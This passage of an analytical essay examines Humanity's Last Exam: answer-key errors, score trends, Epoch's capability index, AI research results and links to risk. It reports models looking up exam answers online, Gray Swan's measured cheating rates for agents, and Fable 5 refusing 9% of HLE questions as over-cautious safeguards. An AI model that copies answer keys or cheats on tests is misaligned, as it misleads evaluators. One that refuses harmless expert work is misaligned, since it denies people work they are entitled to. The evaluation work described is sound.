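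Reviewers can also miss errors, especially when a wrong answer comes with a plausible explanation. Alibaba changed the wording or answer of 26% of the questions. If none of those could be answered correctly in their original form, the ceiling would be 74%. That is probably too low, since some changes only repaired notation or formatting, but the true ceiling could still be below 85%.

HLE will therefore probably saturate at roughly 80% to 90%. A score of 97% on the original questions would be suspicious unless the audits had greatly overstated the errors, because the model would have to match many wrong answers. It could do that most easily if it had seen those answers in training.

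### Trivia and reasoning

FutureHouse's complaint that the oganesson question is trivia could apply to other questions in the exam, including the one about hummingbird tendons. The makers' guidelines allow "trivia and local customs". If most of the questions were like these, a high score would mainly show that a model had memorised a great deal.

But mathematics is the largest subject, and many of its questions need long derivations. Some of the published samples from other subjects also call for reasoning. A chemistry question shows a three-step reaction and asks for the type of each step, which a chemist can work out by counting electrons and applying known rules. Another sample quotes a verse from the Psalms in Hebrew and asks which syllables end in a consonant, according to recent research on medieval pronunciation. A solver needs specialist reading to answer this, but also has to apply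 it to the verse.

The makers also found that accuracy rose steadily with each doubling in the amount a model wrote before answering, up to about 16,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and then fell. This is some evidence that the exam tests reasoning, since extra working should help less with recalling a fact. It is not conclusive, because the questions that models answered at length may have differed from the others in subject or difficulty.

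Official answers can be wrong in mathematics as well as on obscure facts, even though mathematical answers are usually easier to verify. Among the questions that failed Alibaba's first check, the official answer was wrong for 37% of those in mathematics and 38% of those in biology and medicine.

In September 2026 the makers released HLE-Diamond, a cleaned-up set of 1,000 questions split evenly between reasoning and knowledge. Artificial Analysis scores models on each half as well as on the whole. The separate scores could help with the dispute, because an overall score of 75% could mean 75% on both halves, or 95% on knowledge and 55% on reasoning. But the makers chose the even split, so it does not show how the original 2,500 questions divide.

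Scores on HLE-Diamond are not directly comparable with scores on the original exam. Of HLE-Diamond's 1,000 questions, 272 include images, about twice the original proportion. Artificial Analysis gives models that cannot read images only the text of those questions but still scores them on all 1,000, so such a model would be unlikely to score much above 73%. The firm now lists the original HLE among its legacy tests.

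### A version that keeps changing

The makers intended researchers to switch to HLE-Rolling, the regularly updated version, once models reached the noise ceiling on the original exam. The Center for AI Safety released an updated version on 17 September 2026, after a year of internal checks and feedback from outside experts. Models had not reached the ceiling by then, and even in late November the best score on Scale AI's leaderboard for the original exam was 54.8%.

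The September version also replaced some easy questions with harder ones from the held-out set. Replacing questions keeps the exam useful for longer but makes scores from different versions hard to compare, since the same model can score lower on a newer version.

HLE-Rolling could also concentrate errors again. If a question counts as easy when current models give its official answer, then removing easy questions removes mostly sound ones and leaves the wrong answers in place, as the original filter did. HLE-Rolling will have a higher noise ceiling than the original only if its checks remove wrong answers faster than replacing easy questions concentrates them.

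## 2025 and 2026: rising scores, capability forecasts and what the models could do

The best published score on HLE rose from 8% in January 2025 to 74.2% in November 2026. The two scores are not quite comparable because only the later model could use tools such as web search and code. The rise is smaller but still steep when scores with and without tools are compared separately. Over the same period, AI systems began to produce new mathematics and complete some paid freelance work, so people can now compare HLE scores with what models do outside the exam.

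### Scores with and without tools

Most of the scores with tools come from the systems' own developers. The video-call company Zoom collects them up to July 2026 in its *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools*, which includes Zoom's own entry. The latest figure comes from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Most of the scores without tools come from the exam's makers, including the April 2025 figure from Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)* (2025), which used the earlier question set.

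| Date | System | Without tools | With tools |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 2025 | o1 | 8.0% | – |
| February 2025 | OpenAI Deep Research | – | 26.6% |
| April 2025 | Best model on the preview leaderboard | 18.8% | – |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 Heavy | – | 44.4% |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 25.3% | 35.2% |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | – | 50.0% |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% |
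| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | – | 74.2% |

Tools added about 10 points to GPT-5's score and 8 to Mythos Preview's. The top score on the benchmark makers' leaderboard, which excludes tool use, was 54.8% in late November 2026. Without tools, then, the top score has risen about 47 points since January 2025, rather than 66.

Scores also rose unevenly. Claude Fable 5 scored 64.5% with tools in June 2026, slightly below Mythos Preview's score in April. Fable 5.1 later reached 65.6% and Opus 5.5 reached 67.7%. Fable 5.2 then scored more than 6 points higher than either.

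Opus 5.5 scored 68% on HLE-Diamond, according to *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* (2026). It scored almost the same on the original exam, but this is a coincidence, because the tests are different and Artificial Analysis runs HLE-Diamond without tools.

### Answers found online

HLE's questions and answers are public, so a model with web search can sometimes find an answer instead of working it out. Zoom warns that search engines have indexed copies of the exam, along with papers and blogs that discuss it, and marks the entries whose developers mention some kind of filter. The mark is weak evidence of whether a model could look up the answers, because a developer may have filtered without mentioning it, and a filter that blocks only the best-known download site leaves other copies accessible.

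Anthropic went further than that with Mythos Preview, according to the model's *System Card* (2026). It blocked the search tool and the tool that opens pages from reaching known sources that discuss Humanity's Last Exam. Claude Opus 4.6 then read every transcript and flagged those in which Mythos Preview seemed to have retrieved an answer from such a source, and Anthropic marked the confirmed cases wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 could still have missed some cases, but even if every point that tools added came from copied answers, Mythos Preview would still have scored 56.8%.

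Scores without tools have a different weakness. The questions have been online since January 2025, and a model trained after that may have learned some of the answers. Testing models on the benchmark's private questions could reveal this, but Phan and colleagues do not currently publish any results on them. A score of 74.2% is not suspicious in itself, since it is below the noise ceiling.

### The 50% forecast

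When Phan and colleagues released the exam, they called it "plausible" that models would exceed 50% by the end of 2025. GPT-5.2 Pro scored exactly 50.0% with tools on 11 December. The forecast came true on 29 December, when a Zoom system that combines several models scored 53.0%, according to a leaderboard that Zoom runs.

The exam's makers had said that models could plausibly pass 50% by the end of 2025. Models without tools, which is how the makers had tested every model up to that point, did not reach that score. Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, got about 40% of the text-only questions right without tools in Alibaba's tests. With tools, Grok 4 Heavy had already passed 50% on the text-only questions in July. The makers' remark is hard to grade because they gave no probability and didn't specify the conditions. They were right to expect fast progress, because scores without tools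 rose from under 10% to around 40% in a year.

### One scale for many tests

Because single benchmarks saturate, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, combines many of them in its Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, which gives each model a capability, and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope:

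predicted score = logistic(slope × (model capability − benchmark difficulty))

Here logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope controls how fast scores rise with capability, and it is low when a benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks.

A computer looks for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the measured scores. Two models can be compared even if they were tested on different benchmarks, as long as other models' scores link those benchmarks. The paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. HLE was not among them, but it has since been added to the live index, which covers 59 benchmarks and 264 models according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*.

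The formula shows why a saturated test is a poor measure of capability. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a model that scores 50% gains 23 points if its capability rises by one unit, reaching logistic(1), or 73%. A model that scores 95% is already 2.94 units above the benchmark's difficulty, so one more unit adds only 3 points, taking it to logistic(3.94), or 98%. On HLE, 3 points is 75 questions, far fewer than the number whose official answers are in doubt.

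To allow for errors in answer keys, Epoch rescales scores on benchmarks whose error rate it knows, so that the highest achievable score counts as 100%. With the HLE makers' estimated error rate of 15.4%, this adjustment would raise Fable 5.2's score from 74.2% to about 88%, and the top score on the makers' leaderboard from 54.8% to about 65%.

The curve also gives a rough date for saturation if the ceiling is 84.6% and capability grows steadily. After rescaling, the best score with tools rose from −0.78 on the logistic scale in February 2025 to 1.97 in November 2026, or about 1.55 a year. At that pace, it would reach 95% of the ceiling, a raw score of about 80%, in mid-2027. The date would be early 2027 with a ceiling of 80% and late 2027 with a ceiling of 90%. The error could easily be larger than that range, because the estimate is a straight line through two points and the two developers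 used different tools.

### What Epoch infers from the trend

Ho and colleagues found that the most capable models had gained about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Extending this trend for three years gave three more jumps of that size by October 2028. They call this forecast naive because it ignores whatever drives the trend. A forecast made the same way in September 2024 would have been slightly too low, because it would not have accounted for the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

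They also looked for changes in the rate of growth. Their method places one in April 2024, with growth nearly doubling from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. In simulations, the method could usually detect a real doubling within two or three months. But it also reported an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none, so they recommend treating a detection as a reason to investigate further, not as proof.

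They also note that when nearly every model fails a new test, all the data sit on the flat bottom of the curve, and the fit tends to overestimate the test's difficulty. Anyone estimating in January 2025 how far models were from mastering HLE would have had that kind of data.

Epoch AI doesn't claim that any level on the scale amounts to AGI. It sets the units by convention (Claude 3.5 Sonnet is 130 and GPT-5 is 150), calls absolute values meaningless by themselves and recommends only comparisons between models. Ho and colleagues found that capability tracks the length of software task a model can complete, measured by how long a person would need, but they consider that way of reading the scale fairly speculative.

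The main objection to the index is that one number hides uneven abilities. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that relied on images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on the images. The unevenness is much greater between models and people. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* points out that most people score almost perfectly on abstract visual puzzles and close to chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the reverse. No single scale can put both groups in the right order on both tests, so the post uses four.

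The objection matters less for ranking models, because the single number predicts most benchmark scores fairly well. It matters a great deal for AGI, which requires ability in all areas. It applies more strongly to HLE than to the index, because HLE is one exam in a format that suits language models and that nearly all people do badly in.

### Research came before saturation

In November 2026 AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The same month, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a linear-time algorithm for minimum spanning trees, a problem that had been open for decades. The algorithm finds the links with the smallest total length that connect a whole network, in time proportional to the network's size. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), quotes the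 three researchers' statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". The AI was OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, whose predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had scored 57.2% on HLE with tools.

According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 also solved two open problems in black hole physics and wrote a machine-checkable version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours.

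In January 2025, Kevin Zhou, the Berkeley physicist who contributed to the exam, worried that an AI might answer its questions and still be of little use in research. Instead, AI was making research contributions while it still missed at least a quarter of the questions. Zhou was right that the two abilities are different, but AI did not develop them in the order that critics had in mind.

The reasons for this are fairly ordinary. A mathematician can choose a promising problem, let a model try it many times and use a proof checker to throw out the failures, so one success is enough. HLE allows one attempt at each question, some questions test obscure facts, and the answer key is sometimes wrong. The laboratories also have stronger unreleased models, which published scores don't measure.

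Readers can use Anthropic's comparison of four models to check HLE against practical work. The Remote Labor Index, from the same two organisations as HLE, gives AI systems real freelance projects and counts how often the result is good enough for a client to accept. Terminal-Bench-Science has models carry out scientific computing tasks by typing commands.

| Model | HLE with tools | Remote Labor Index | Terminal-Bench-Science |
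| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 74.2% | 41.3% | 74.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.7% | 21.3% | 58.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.6% | 17.9% | 52.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.2% | 20.8% | 68.1% |

Fable 5.2 leads on all three measures. Among the other models, GPT-6 Astra has the lowest score on HLE but the highest on the science tasks. From Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, the HLE score rose by less than 9 points while the share of acceptable freelance projects more than doubled. Four models in one developer's table are limited evidence, but a reader who saw only the HLE scores would have badly misjudged GPT-6 Astra and missed how much more work Fable 5.2 could do than Fable 5.1.

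Even so, the best of these models, at 41.3%, failed on most of the freelance projects. Mistakes on easy tasks are probably part of why strong models are still awkward to rely on. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, tested 18 models on 544 simple prompts, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four close variants. The top five models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right. When a family counted only if the model got all four variants right on every attempt, their average fell to 85.8%. Visual perception was involved in 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less on visual tasks than on text.

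That figure needs the same caution as HLE's early scores. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, and they wanted failures that would look absurd to a person, so the figure overstates how often models fail at easy tasks in general. It does show that models that do well on expert questions also fail this way. HLE would not reveal these failures, because it has no easy questions and scores each question only once.

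Some people already use the word AGI for these models. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI at work, called Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI". Mollick judged it on open-ended work of the kind that HLE leaves out, asking it to hack some hardware, start a profitable business and do original academic research.

### From expert knowledge to danger

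HLE was not designed to measure danger. Its rules exclude questions related to weapons of mass destruction, its questions don't require a model to pursue a goal on its own, and its grading doesn't assess how a model behaves. Transcripts of runs with tools can provide some evidence about behaviour, such as a model looking up the answer key, but the score alone does not.

Conduct varies widely even among models from leading developers. The security startup Gray Swan measured how often AI agents cheated across 25 scenarios in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Both Gemini models come from Google, so knowing the developer would not be enough to predict the rate. Cheating is only one kind of bad conduct, and a low rate in these scenarios does not guarantee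 a low rate in others.

It is still reasonable to treat HLE scores as relevant to risk. Someone trying to make a biological weapon needs to know a lot of biology, and a model with expert knowledge of a hundred subjects probably has much of what they lack. Anthropic warns that Fable 5.2's abilities in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity are advanced enough for people to misuse them to build bioweapons or launch wide-reaching cyberattacks.

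Some HLE questions trigger Fable 5's safeguards. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5, the safeguards passed about 8% of all tasks to a weaker model, mostly science questions from tests that included HLE. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 refused 9% of HLE questions and scored 53%. If the refusals counted as wrong answers, it got about 58% of the remaining questions right.

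The refusal of one HLE question in eleven is better evidence that ordinary and dangerous expertise are hard to tell apart than that those questions were close to dangerous knowledge. The organisers had banned weapons questions, and Anthropic later changed the biology safeguards because they were blocking too many harmless requests. The difficulty of separating the two kinds of expertise still supports the argument to some extent. Some kinds of harm require expert knowledge, and a model that scored 5% on HLE would be a less worrying assistant than one that scored 75%.

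HLE is an indirect way to find this out, and more direct tests exist. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3% on a test of cyberattack scenarios, up from 61.7% for Mythos 5.1. Two products with the same knowledge can also pose quite different risks, depending on their safeguards and who can use them. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Mythos lacks Fable's strong cyber and biology safeguards and is available only to approved organisations.

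Another argument is that the speed of the rise is itself a warning, whatever the exam measures. If models can go from failing nearly every question to answering most of them in under two years, governments and laboratories may have equally little time to prepare for abilities that matter more. This is broadly right, but HLE exaggerates the speed. Its makers picked questions that the models of 2024 failed, and the highest recent scores include help from tools. The S-shaped curve also exaggerates it. With a slope of 1, one more unit of capability raises a score of 5% to only 12%, but a score of 50% to 73%. Scores can therefore rise faster in the middle of the range even when capability grows at a constant rate. For this reason, Ho and colleagues caution against inferring an acceleration from benchmarks that saturate in quick succession. Their own estimate, that progress across many benchmarks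 nearly doubled in pace in 2024, is better evidence than HLE scores that the time to prepare may be short.
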